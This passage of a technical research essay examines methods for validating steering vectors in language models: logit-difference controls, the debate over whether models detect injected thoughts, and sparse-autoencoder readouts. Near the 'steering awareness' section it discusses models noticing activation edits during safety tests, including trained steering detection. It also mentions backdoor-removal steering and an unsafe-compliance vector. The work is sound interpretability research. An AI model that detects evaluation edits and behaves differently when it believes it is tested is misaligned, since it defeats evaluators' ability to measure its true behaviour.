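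Shih and colleagues used only one random vector per model, so the scores of 0.175 and −0.316 are weak evidence about random vectors in general. The second score may be negative because the model still slightly favoured correct answers after the shuffling and the random edit disrupted this preference, but another random vector might have given a different result. They also chose one task, layer and strength for each model because steering worked well with that combination. The difference between the two scores could come from any of those choices, so it is not good evidence of a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

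They also tried a stricter comparison, using a nearly perpendicular vector with the same first-order effect on the answer score as the task vector. It scored only 0.097 in Qwen and −0.137 in Llama. Rounding made the norms differ by about one part in 10,000, more than the tolerance they had set beforehand, so they treated the result as inconclusive. That mismatch seems too small to explain such a large gap, but this comparison also used only one constructed direction for each task vector.

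## Separating a specific effect from general disruption of behaviour

Unlike comparison vectors, behavioural controls keep the same edit and change what the model is asked. If the invented fear vector makes the model decline gambles but also makes it less sure that Paris is in France, at least part of its effect is unrelated to fear. The experimenter can ask unrelated questions with known answers, reverse them so that the correct answer changes, test the model's abilities and fluency, and repeat these tests at every steering strength.

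### Answer rates and logit differences

An obvious control is to ask "Is Paris in Spain?" with the vector in place and count how often the model says "Yes". The count can stay at zero even if the vector strongly favours "Yes". Let δ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If the model must choose between the two,

P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−δ))

The effect of a push of +3 depends on where δ starts:

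| Unedited answer | δ before | δ after | P(Yes) before | P(Yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "No" | −8 | −5 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Doubtful "No" | −2 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

In 100 sampled answers, the steered model would say "Yes" about 73 times to the second question, but probably once or never to the first. An experimenter who compared only these rates would conclude that the vector affects only the second question. The logit difference shows that the vector shifts the model toward "Yes" by the same amount on both, and measuring it takes one run per question instead of a hundred.

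A test that uses only the "Yes" and "No" logits can't detect when the model would have written nonsense instead, so the experimenter should also report the combined probability of the two answers.

### Reversed questions and compression towards uncertainty

A disruptive vector may weaken whatever answer the model was going to give, instead of favouring one word. This compresses answers towards uncertainty, so δ, the Yes-minus-No logit difference, rises for a confident "No" and falls for a confident "Yes". Normalisation is one reason to expect this, because a large edit dilutes the original content. If the vector favoured neither answer and later layers did not compensate, δ would shrink in the same proportion as that content. At a relative size of 1, where the content keeps 71% of its usual scale, a δ of −10 would become −7.1 and a δ of −2 would become −1.4. The first question would move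 by 2.9 and the second by only 0.6, solely because the first started further from zero.

Controls whose correct answer is always "No" can't distinguish this from a bias towards "Yes", because both raise δ. Questions whose correct answer is "Yes" can, since compression lowers δ on those. A simple model of the shift on any question is

shift = b − kδ + s

where δ is the unedited value, b is a general bias towards "Yes", k is the proportion lost to compression, and s is whatever the vector does to this question in particular. For unrelated questions s should be zero, so a matched pair of them gives b and k.

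Suppose the invented model answers "Yes" or "No" when offered a gamble, and a typical gamble starts with a 30% chance of refusal:

| Question | δ without vector | δ with vector | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | +8.0 | +6.4 | −1.6 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | −8.0 | −7.2 | +0.8 |
| Will you take this gamble? | +0.85 | −0.20 | −1.05 |

The model still answers both factual questions correctly more than 99% of the time, so a control based on accuracy would not detect a problem. But the two shifts give b = −0.4 and k = 0.15, which predict a shift of −0.53 on the gamble. That would raise refusals from 30% to 42% without any effect specific to gambling. Only the remaining −0.52 needs another explanation.

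Compression may be nonlinear, so two extreme questions are not enough. Some controls should start from about the same δ as the question under study. For the gambles, these could be low-stakes everyday choices, such as whether to take a window seat. Reversing the gambling question also helps, because a more cautious model should answer "No" more often to "Will you take this gamble?" and "Yes" more often to "Will you keep the sure sum?"

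### Ability, fluency and the whole dose curve

Controls and tests of general ability need to use the same layer, token positions and strength as the main experiment, because otherwise they test a different edit. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, in 16 models. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The experimenter should therefore also have the model write freely at each strength and check that the text is coherent and on topic.

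Results at a single strength are easy to misread. If steering shifts δ equally for two questions that start from different values, one answer will usually flip at a lower strength than the other. Plotting δ against strength for both questions shows whether the curves differ in shape or only in starting point. A specific effect should appear at strengths where δ has barely changed for the controls, including those with a similar starting point.

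### Models that report an injected thought

These controls were central to a dispute over whether language models can detect edits to their own activations. The dispute began with *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study of Claude models by a researcher at Anthropic, which makes them. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

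To build a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer. Another Claude model judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

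Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey concluded that the models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is unreliable.

To test whether injection simply turns "No" into "Yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "No". Half were factual, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about the model, such as whether it was human. The model did not answer "Yes" more often. In another variant, the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This tested whether the vector made it claim a detection only to bring up the injected word. Opus 4.1 still reported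 detections in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors were less effective, as expected if the effect were specific. They needed the norm of a concept vector at strength 8, compared with 2 for the main results, and even then produced detections in only 9 of 100 trials.

The control questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lindsey reported them as answer rates. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or log-odds of "Yes" (δ) of about −3.5. Adding 3 to δ would raise that rate to 38%. On a factual question where δ starts at −8, the same increase would leave the model answering "Yes" less than 1% of the time. Steering could therefore have raised δ equally on both kinds of question and still produced the published rates.

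### The same shift on control questions in open models

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, measured the logit difference directly in Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. The vector was the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in normal type. Godet asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1+1=3.

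Without steering, the model answered "No" to both questions. As the strength rose, δ rose in much the same way on both, and it also varied similarly across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model claimed to detect a thought but still denied that 1+1=3. An experimenter who counted answers only at that strength would have found apparent introspection and no effect on the control question. Godet attributed the effect in these models to noise.

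That seems right for the curves Godet published, but it may not hold for every vector or model. A reader repeated the test with single-word vectors in two Gemma models, and for some concepts the two curves rose together. For others, such as "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter model, there was a strength at which δ rose on the detection question but was below its unsteered value on the control, which a general push towards "Yes" would not cause.

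Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, ran a larger version on 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. For each model, Sridharan computed

score = (shift in δ on the detection question) − (shift in δ on factual questions)

where every factual question had the correct answer "No". A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score.

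The average was +0.013, but individual models scored far from zero in both directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The reported 95% interval for the average, from −0.14 to +0.16, is too narrow to describe this variation between models. Because the scores vary so much, the average is a poor guide to how another model would score, and an interval that treated the 14 models as the sample would extend at least a full logit on either side of it.

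Much of the variation may come from differences in the unedited answers. In *The Logit Experiment*, Sridharan reports that the 32-billion-parameter model began at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. Injection raised these values by 0.72 and 3.55, giving a score (the detection shift minus the factual shift) of −2.83. If injection had simply compressed every answer toward zero by 40%, as it did the factual ones, the detection question would have moved by 0.96 and the score would have been about −2.6. The negative score is therefore little evidence against introspection in this model. A positive score would be equally weak evidence for introspection in a model that starts with an unusually confident "No" on the detection question.

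Sridharan also compared the detection shift with the factual shift across individual combinations of concept, layer and strength. The factual shift accounted for 80% of the variance in the detection shift in the 8-billion-parameter model and 88% in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the correlation was 0.40 near the start of the network and 0.996 near the end, where an injection leaves little computation that could affect the two questions differently. A strong correlation does not exclude a specific effect, because one question could always shift twice as far as the other. However, raising the strength did not reveal such an effect, as the average score got worse in all three models.

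Sridharan then reversed the questions, asking whether this was a control trial without an injection and, for comparison, whether the Earth is round. Under compression, the factual answers should move towards "No". They did in several models, including Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, and a general bias towards "Yes" can't explain that shift. But in Gemma-1B both kinds of question moved towards "Yes", and in Mistral-123B the factual answers moved towards "Yes" while the detection answer moved towards "No". The pattern was clearer when Sridharan plotted individual questions instead of model averages. Large positive and large negative values of δ both tended to shrink in magnitude.

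### Naming the right concept

The main evidence for introspection is the model's initial "Yes", because the vector can help the model name the concept afterwards. A model that only becomes less sure of "No" has no obvious way to name the concept, but Lindsey's vector remained active while the model wrote its answer, and a vector for oceans makes the word "oceans" more likely. Once the model has written that the thought is about something, the vector can supply the word. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. Lindsey's judge rejected answers that named the concept before claiming a detection, but that rule doesn't prevent leakage afterwards. Lindsey agrees that it is unsurprising for the model to talk about the concept after a detection.

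Sridharan tested whether that "Yes" depends on the concept by asking about a thought of one concept, such as oceans, while injecting a vector for another, such as masquerades. A matching vector did not move δ significantly further towards "Yes" than a mismatched one in any of the 14 models. This counts against the idea that the models read the content of the injection when answering, but they could still be detecting that something is out of place without identifying what it is. Naming oceans in the question might make an injected ocean vector less out of place, and so harder to detect.

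One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) objected in a comment on the post that Sridharan had left the steering on while the model answered. In their own experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers added the vector while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed it before asking about the injection. The vector could therefore affect the answer only through the keys and values that attention had stored for the earlier tokens.

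When the prompt only described the injection, the injection had almost no effect. The probability of "Yes" was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. After the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier computations, the figures were 0.8% and 39.9%. Converting these averages to logits suggests that the document did more than bring the model closer to the point where a small push flips the answer. The injection shifted the answer by about 0.4 logits without the document and about 4.4 with it. If the injection were only compressing the logits, the shift would be slightly smaller with the document, because the model started out less confident in "No".

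Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four kinds of control question, and the figures below are changes in the probability of "Yes":

| Control questions | Typical probability of "Yes" without injection | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer clearly "No" | about 0% | under 0.2 points |
| Correct answer clearly "Yes" | about 100% | under 0.2 points |
| Matters of opinion, such as pineapple on pizza | about 50% | 8.0 points |
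| Common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids | unreliable | 25.8 points |

The first two rows are weak evidence against Godet and Sridharan's objection, because a probability near 0% or 100% can hide a large shift in logits. The other two rows are more useful because the probabilities of those answers can shift easily. The largest change on the introspection question, 39.1 points, was greater than the change in either of those rows. But in several prompting conditions the misconception questions shifted more than the introspection question did, so uncertainty about the answer evidently accounts for some of the effect.

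They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled between trials. Answering with a number prevents the vector from supplying the answer simply by favouring a word. They measured success by mutual information, the number of bits that the answer Y reveals about the injected concept X:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer is zero if the two are unrelated, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the answers are always right. It was 0.61 bits without the explanatory document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompting conditions. In that best condition, the model identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases but never identified "cats" or "bread".

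Disruption that carries no information about the concept could not produce these results. But they are weaker evidence of introspection than they seem, because the stored keys and values may carry the concept forward much as an earlier mention of the word would. A model could then pick the item that best fits the conversation without representing that anyone had injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that mutual information was highest in a condition where detection was at chance. Across the 24 conditions, detection and identification were correlated in this model (0.68), but were not significantly correlated in either of two larger models.

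### A circuit behind the detections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the computation that makes a model answer "Yes" when asked whether it detects an injection. In Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, several versions of the prompt gave moderate detection rates with no false alarms. In one version, they told the model that injections were rare and that it should be conservative.

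If detection depended on a single direction that favoured "Yes", then for two concept vectors A and B, at most one of A − B and B − A could trigger it. Macar and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, and both differences triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards "Yes", but it does not rule out compression, because compression would give opposite vectors the same effect.

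The researchers then traced the effect through Gemma's MLP layers. Certain features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the main gates to their unsteered values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving the gates their steered values without an injection produced claims of detection in up to 25.1% of trials.

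The circuit explains how an injection can turn a "No" into a "Yes", but the explanation might fit either side of the dispute. Many of the gates respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions in general. If they also help produce the "No" to "Is the Earth flat?", suppressing them would weaken both answers, and the circuit would be a mechanism for compression. If they don't, it would be hard to call the effect general. A useful test would measure how much an injection suppresses the same gates on factual questions with a similar δ.

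Detection depends on the model answering differently with and without an injection, and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to create that difference. Before post-training, Gemma output a claim of detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. After post-training, it outputs "No" by default, and an injection can change that answer.

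A localisation test avoids the choice between "Yes" and "No". The experimenter might add the vector at one of five sentences, chosen at random, and ask the model which one. Compression would push the answers towards an even spread, and a bias towards one number would be right only a fifth of the time, so neither can raise accuracy above 20%. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet later found above-chance detection on a task without "Yes" or "No" answers. This counts against the view that Godet's earlier post supports, at least as a complete explanation. It does not show whether the model detects an edit to its activations or just picks whichever sentence seems odd.

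### Detecting an edit or anything unusual

Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, in which some part of the network responds when activations differ from what the context would predict. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in an experiment with only normal and steered trials, "my activations were edited" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. They added a third condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they did not edit its activations.

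Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also often classified the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. That answer is fairly reasonable when the only alternative is that nothing happened, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-way test.

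Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports are not enough to show introspection. A rule that flagged an edit whenever an activation's norm passed some threshold would also be accurate, but it wouldn't count as introspection. They do not conclude that the models can't introspect, and they accept that a system might monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this research for Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. He calls the results "fairly messy" and judges that the complicating factors generally undermine the case for introspection, though without settling it. The best candidates for introspection are proprietary models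 whose activations outsiders cannot edit, so Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different, which seems fair. An easy place to start would be the logit differences for Lindsey's 20 control questions across all strengths.

### Steering awareness as a confound

A model that reacts to being perturbed at all might behave differently under almost any steering vector. It could become more cautious because something in the context doesn't fit, whatever the vector represents. This could confound a study of fear and gambling whether or not detecting an injection counts as introspection. Such a reaction is one possible reason that six of 20 vectors for unrelated concepts in the invented experiment increased refusals at least as much as the fear vector did. Controls that use random vectors may miss it, because random vectors triggered fewer detections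 than concept vectors of the same norm in Lindsey's experiment.

Concepts differ greatly in how detectable they are. In Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues found a detection rate of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". To test whether detectability affects refusals, the experimenter could measure detection rates for a set of unrelated vectors, rescale the vectors to the norm of the fear vector, and see whether the more detectable ones also make the model decline more gambles. If so, the experimenter needs to compare the fear vector with vectors that are equally detectable. The experimenter could also try an obsession prompt like the one Singh and colleagues used. If telling the model that it is obsessed with oceans also makes it decline gambles, fear is probably not needed to explain the refusals.

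Asking the steered model whether it notices anything is a poor substitute for these tests. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 if it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. A denial is not much more informative. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers (the logit lens) and found a strong "Yes" signal around layer 60 of 64. It faded in the last few layers, so the model could still answer "No". Such a signal could influence other behaviour without the model reporting it.

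Detection of steering is an especially awkward confound in safety tests. To see how a model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested, researchers sometimes steer it away from representing that it is. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that models will not notice such edits, and a model that did notice would have new evidence that it was being tested. Training can make detection far more reliable. Macar and colleagues raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts by training a single added vector, and they cite work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. Experimenters therefore need to measure detectability again for each new model or version.

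## Using a sparse autoencoder to check which features changed

Behavioural tests can show that a steering vector has a specific effect, but not what it changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a partial view of those changes. The experimenter compares its feature values in an edited run with those in an unedited run, and the difference is the SAE readout. If the invented fear vector raises a feature that normally fires on frightening text, this supports the label "fear". However, some ways of taking the readout would show that increase regardless of what the model did with the vector.

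### Taking the readout

Suppose the experimenter adds the fear vector at layer 12 and has an SAE for layer 16. The steps are:

1. Choose the target feature in advance, by finding one that fires on frightening text but not on neutral text. The sentences should be different from those used to build the vector.
2. Run the model on the same fixed text with and without the vector, and record the full activations at layer 16, h′ and h, at the same token positions.
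3. Encode both activations and subtract, which gives Δz_f = z_f(h′) − z_f(h) for each feature f.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with comparison vectors of the same norm.
5. Compare the target feature's value in the edited run, z_f(h′), with the values it takes on natural text.
6. Check that the SAE reconstructs the edited activations about as well as the unedited ones.

Choosing the feature first matters because an SAE has so many features. Even if the fear vector were no different from the comparison vectors, about 164 of 16,384 features would rise by more than they do under 99% of those vectors. Some of the 164 would probably have labels that sound related to fear.

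In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took readouts of this kind for 300 features in each of four models. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan added a feature's decoder direction to the last token's activation at layer 12 and recorded how the features at layer 16 changed on the same 48-token passages. The gap between the two layers in the other models ranged from one layer in the smallest model to four in Llama-3.1-8B.

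Comparison vectors are necessary because many features in later layers respond to almost any edit. In their study of injected thoughts, Macar and colleagues identified hundreds of thousands of MLP features whose activity grew with the strength of the injection. Some were specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responded to "granite", but a feature for interjections and informal transitions responded to "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations". An experimenter who injected only "bread" might have mistaken the second feature for part of the model's representation of bread.

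For the fifth step, one could divide the change by the feature's standard deviation on natural data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does this for a driving model, after editing camera images to turn a green light red or add a pedestrian. But the standard deviation can mislead when a feature is rarely active. A feature that is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, so every ordinary activation is about ten standard deviations high. Comparing the edited value with the percentiles of the feature's values on tokens where it fires is safer.

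### Why the edited layer is a poor place to read

A readout at the layer that receives the vector is nearly circular. Before the threshold function, feature f has the input

a_f(h) = w_f·h + b_f

where w_f holds its encoder weights and b_f is its bias. Adding αv changes this input by

a_f(h + αv) − a_f(h) = α w_f·v

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt or on anything the model computes, so the experimenter could calculate it without running the model. If the encoder weights have norm 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the fear vector, which has norm 16, the input rises by 8 on every prompt. The readout varies between prompts only because of the threshold. If the threshold is 2, a feature whose input was −3 goes from 0 to 5, while one whose input was −7 stays at 0.

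A difference-of-means vector makes the check even more circular. Because a feature's input is linear in h, w_f·v for the raw vector equals the feature's average input on the frightening sentences minus its average input on the neutral ones. The experimenter chose the fear feature because it distinguishes frightening text from neutral text, so adding the vector will almost certainly raise it. The readout repeats the contrast that produced the vector, multiplied by four in the invented case because the experimenter had scaled the vector up. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. In those terms, the experimenter is using a probe to detect a vector built from the contrast the probe was chosen to detect.

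Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, turns this predictability to practical use. If p_f is the share of token positions at which feature f normally fires, a small edit changes that share by roughly

Δp_f ∝ p_f(1 − p_f) w_f·v

Morise designs steering vectors from this formula without generating any steered text. This is convenient for control, but it means a readout that agrees with the formula is no evidence of how the model processed the vector.

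The features that respond most at the edited layer may also be largely unrelated to the behaviour. Macar and colleagues trained a vector to improve the detection of injections. At the layer where they added it, the features most aligned with it concerned function words and punctuation. When they projected the vector onto the vocabulary, they found a direction favouring "yes" that became prominent a few layers later. Because a feature can respond strongly to an edit and still barely affect the output, they multiply each feature's response by its influence on the output.

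The edited layer is still a reasonable place to check whether features stay within their natural ranges and whether the SAE can reconstruct the activation.

### What a later layer adds

At a later layer L, the model has had a chance to respond to the vector. The edited activation there is

h′_L = h_L + αv + r

where r is the total change in what the layers in between write to the stream. For a later feature with encoder weights w, the change in input is α w·v + w·r. Only the second term depends on how the model processed the vector.

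Because of the first term, a later readout can also be partly circular. The vector is still part of the stream there, and an SAE a few layers later may well have a fear feature that points in a similar direction. To separate the two terms, the experimenter can add αv directly to the unedited activation at layer L and encode the result. This gives the readout that would have occurred if the layers in between had not responded to the vector. If it matches the real readout, their response added nothing to the target feature.

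Duan gives an approximation for small edits that covers both terms. Adding a direction d with strength α changes later feature j by about

Δz_j ≈ α ∇z_j(h)·d

where the gradient is taken with respect to the activation at the edited layer. The approximation has a blind spot, because the gradient is zero for a feature that is well below its threshold. The formula therefore predicts that such a feature stays silent, even if a large edit would switch it on. Since the fear feature is probably silent on most gambling prompts, the experimenter needs to run the edited model instead of relying on the gradient.

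Morise took readouts at several depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment added a steering vector at layer 16, at a single token position, and encoded the activations at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 with a separate SAE for each. The vector was meant to make the model ask a particular kind of question, and Morise had a large set of such questions as a target. To compare all the features at once, the experiment used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over features:

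J = Σ_f [H((p_f + q_f)/2) − ½H(p_f) − ½H(q_f)]

Here p_f is how often feature f fires in the edited run, q_f is how often it fires on the target questions, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. J is zero if each feature fires as often in the edited run as it does on the target questions.

At each layer, J formed a rough parabola as steering strength varied, with its minimum at a similar strength across layers. Morise concludes that the edit produces a structured response in later layers. That is plausible, but the curves could look much the same just because the vector remains in the stream, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. J also depends only on how often features fire, so a feature pushed to ten times its natural maximum would count the same as one at an ordinary value.

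### Holding the text fixed

If the steered model writes its own answer, the readout mixes the effect of the vector with the effect of the new words. Suppose it writes "I'm terrified of losing the money". A fear feature would fire on that sentence in the unsteered model too, even if a person had typed it. The readout would then show only that the model's text mentions fear.

The invented experiment can avoid this problem by reading the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. To study a longer answer, the experimenter can write one in advance and feed it to both runs token by token, in place of the model's own output. Morise did this with 200 texts, adding the vector at one of four preset positions in each.

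Morise also ran a version that kept the one token the model generated under steering instead of replacing it with the prepared token. The readout at the next position was almost the same in both versions, so changing one word made little difference. Free generation could still distort the readout, because the words of a whole answer can drift much further from the unsteered text. The effect of the vector itself seemed to fade quickly. Most of what remained at the next position came from pooling activations over a four-token window, which still included the edited token.

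When the behaviour appears only in free text, the experimenter can separate the two effects by saving the steered answer and passing it through the model again without the vector. If the fear feature is as active on that run as it was during steering, the words alone account for the readout.

### Measuring what steering does to the text

Reading the steered text without the vector can also be the main measurement. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used it to find out what a vector makes a model write. They generated text with and without steering, fed both sets back through Gemma-2-2B, and encoded the activations at layer 12. The effect of the vector was the difference in average feature activations:

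y = mean z(steered text) − mean z(unsteered text)

They steered with the decoder direction of each of the SAE's 16,384 features and generated 896 passages of 32 tokens per feature. This avoids the circularity at the edited layer because the steering vector is absent when the SAE is run on the text. A feature's activation can rise only if the steered model generated words that activate it.

One example is a feature that fires on the names of months. Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The features that rose included those for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year, but the month feature itself was not among the ten largest changes. It turned out to fire only on a month that followed a day, as in "1st of January", and a year often comes next. Similarly, steering with a feature that fires on "say" increased a feature for "hello". Steering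 with a wedding feature, however, increased the wedding feature itself, along with one for wedding invitations and venues.

These results show that the text on which a feature fires is a poor guide to what the feature will make the model do. An experimenter who assumed that the month feature represented months would have wrongly expected steering with it to produce more mentions of months. The feature might instead help the model predict what follows a date.

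The largest change in the month experiment was in another feature, 6810, which has no clear meaning and fires on 45% of tokens. Its average rose by 4.58, more than three times as much as any other feature's. It also topped the list for the "say" feature, followed by feature 7507, which fires on 48% of tokens. Features that fire often can dominate these lists because even modest shifts add up in the average when they occur at many positions.

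Comparison vectors would help to identify such features. Chalnev and colleagues also used 50,000 steering vectors to fit a linear model that predicts y from the vector, with a constant term for each feature. Features 6810 and 7507 had some of the largest constants, which is roughly what one would expect if they tended to rise under steering in general.

Chalnev and colleagues used the fitted model to design vectors that increase a chosen feature in the text. They combined the text's coherence and its match to the intended topic into one score. Across nine topics, the new vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for decoder directions. The score is evidently useful for studying steering, but it measures only what the model writes. If a steered model answers only "No" to a gamble, that word doesn't show whether anything like fear came before it.

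### Why not encode the vector alone

It is tempting to skip the two runs and put the steering vector itself through the SAE's encoder, as if it were an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this fails. They built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from pairs of answers to the same questions. They then encoded it with an SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros, which has no content to find. The table combines the five most active features for each:

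| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The same two features were the most active for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Someone who looked up the labels of those features would therefore learn nothing about corrigibility.

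The cause is the encoder's bias. Every natural activation at this layer contains some components that hardly depend on the text, and one of these gives feature 4888 a strongly negative input. During training, the SAE learned a bias of about 86 to offset this, so the feature's total input is usually near zero. The component is present in the activations for both sets of prompts, so it cancels in a difference of means. The encoder still adds the bias, and without the negative input to offset it, the feature fires strongly.

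The steering vector was also much shorter than a normal activation, but scaling it up before encoding doesn't help, because multiplying the vector by a constant cannot restore a component that the subtraction removed. Scaling may even make the result worse. The corrigibility vector contributed about 6 of feature 4888's activation of 95, and a vector ten times as long would contribute about 60 on top of the bias.

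Subtracting the zero vector's reading would remove the bias from features that are already active, but the SAE still could not represent a steering vector that works by reducing a feature, because its feature activations cannot be negative. Of the features that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative set. The vector should therefore push many of these features down, but the encoder can only give them an activation of zero, the same as an irrelevant feature. Other behaviours gave similar results. Among the 100 features that differed most between the two sets of prompts, 44 to 58 were lower on the positive set.

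A reduction in one feature can look like an increase in another. Feature 14004 fired on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, which suggests that the vector suppresses it. Feature 3517 rarely fired on either set, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. If both directions have length one, subtracting 10 units along the direction of feature 14004 adds 8.2 units along that of feature 3517. When Mayne and colleagues encoded the vector, feature 14004 had an activation of zero and feature 3517 appeared to be active.

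### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations from each pair of prompts before subtracting. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations on the positive and negative prompts, the decomposition is

Δz = mean[z(h⁺) − z(h⁻)]

Another option is to encode the activations from the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtract the negative feature values from the positive ones. Both inputs are natural activations, so the encoder's bias has something to offset. Because the subtraction comes last, a feature that is stronger on the negative prompts gets a negative value. On the corrigibility prompts, feature 14004 would fall and feature 3517 would barely change. However, each pair involves two encodings, each with its own error. Mayne and colleagues also note that someone would need to show that the result steers the model in the same way as the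 original vector.

The remedy describes the prompts used to build a vector, but the vector may have a different effect when added to other text. Mayne and colleagues give a reason in an appendix. Subtracting a feature's direction lowers the feature if it is active on the current prompt, but may instead activate a feature that points the opposite way if it is inactive. The readout from the two runs accounts for this by encoding the activations that the experimenter edited. It should include enough prompts to show whether the vector's effect varies between them.

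A later paper, *SAE-SSV* (2025), uses a method close to the proposed remedy. It encodes positive and negative examples, subtracts one average from the other, and trains a steering vector in feature space starting from the difference. Another approach keeps the SAE's decoder directions but replaces the encoder with a search for a few directions whose weighted sum approximates the vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried this on the two behaviours in its title, and *Line of Sight* (2025) applied a version to models that process both images and text. A search avoids the bias, but it still has to choose between explanations when two features point in nearly opposite directions.

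In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (September 2026) instead trained a small SAE on differences between activations, so steering vectors are the kind of input it learned to reconstruct. It has only 16 features, about four of which are active at a time, and its decoder has no bias. Its feature activations cannot be negative either, but it can learn a separate feature for each direction of change.

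Hiramatsu and colleagues applied a small SAE to a vector for unsafe answers, which they expected to make models comply with harmful requests. In three of four combinations of model and layer, the vector did not increase compliance. A possible reason is that some of the SAE's features made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. When the researchers removed one such direction from the vector, the compliance score rose from 0.057 to 0.352 in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, and by between 0.002 and 0.070 in the other three combinations. At least in the first case, the SAE had identified a direction that affected behaviour. A small SAE can help to detect a mixed vector, such as one that combines fear and urgency, but it cannot establish what the model's later layers do with that vector.

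### Reconstruction error as a warning

An SAE's features describe only the part of an activation that it can reconstruct. If an edit takes the activation outside the range the SAE learned from, the feature values may mean little. The usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − μ‖²

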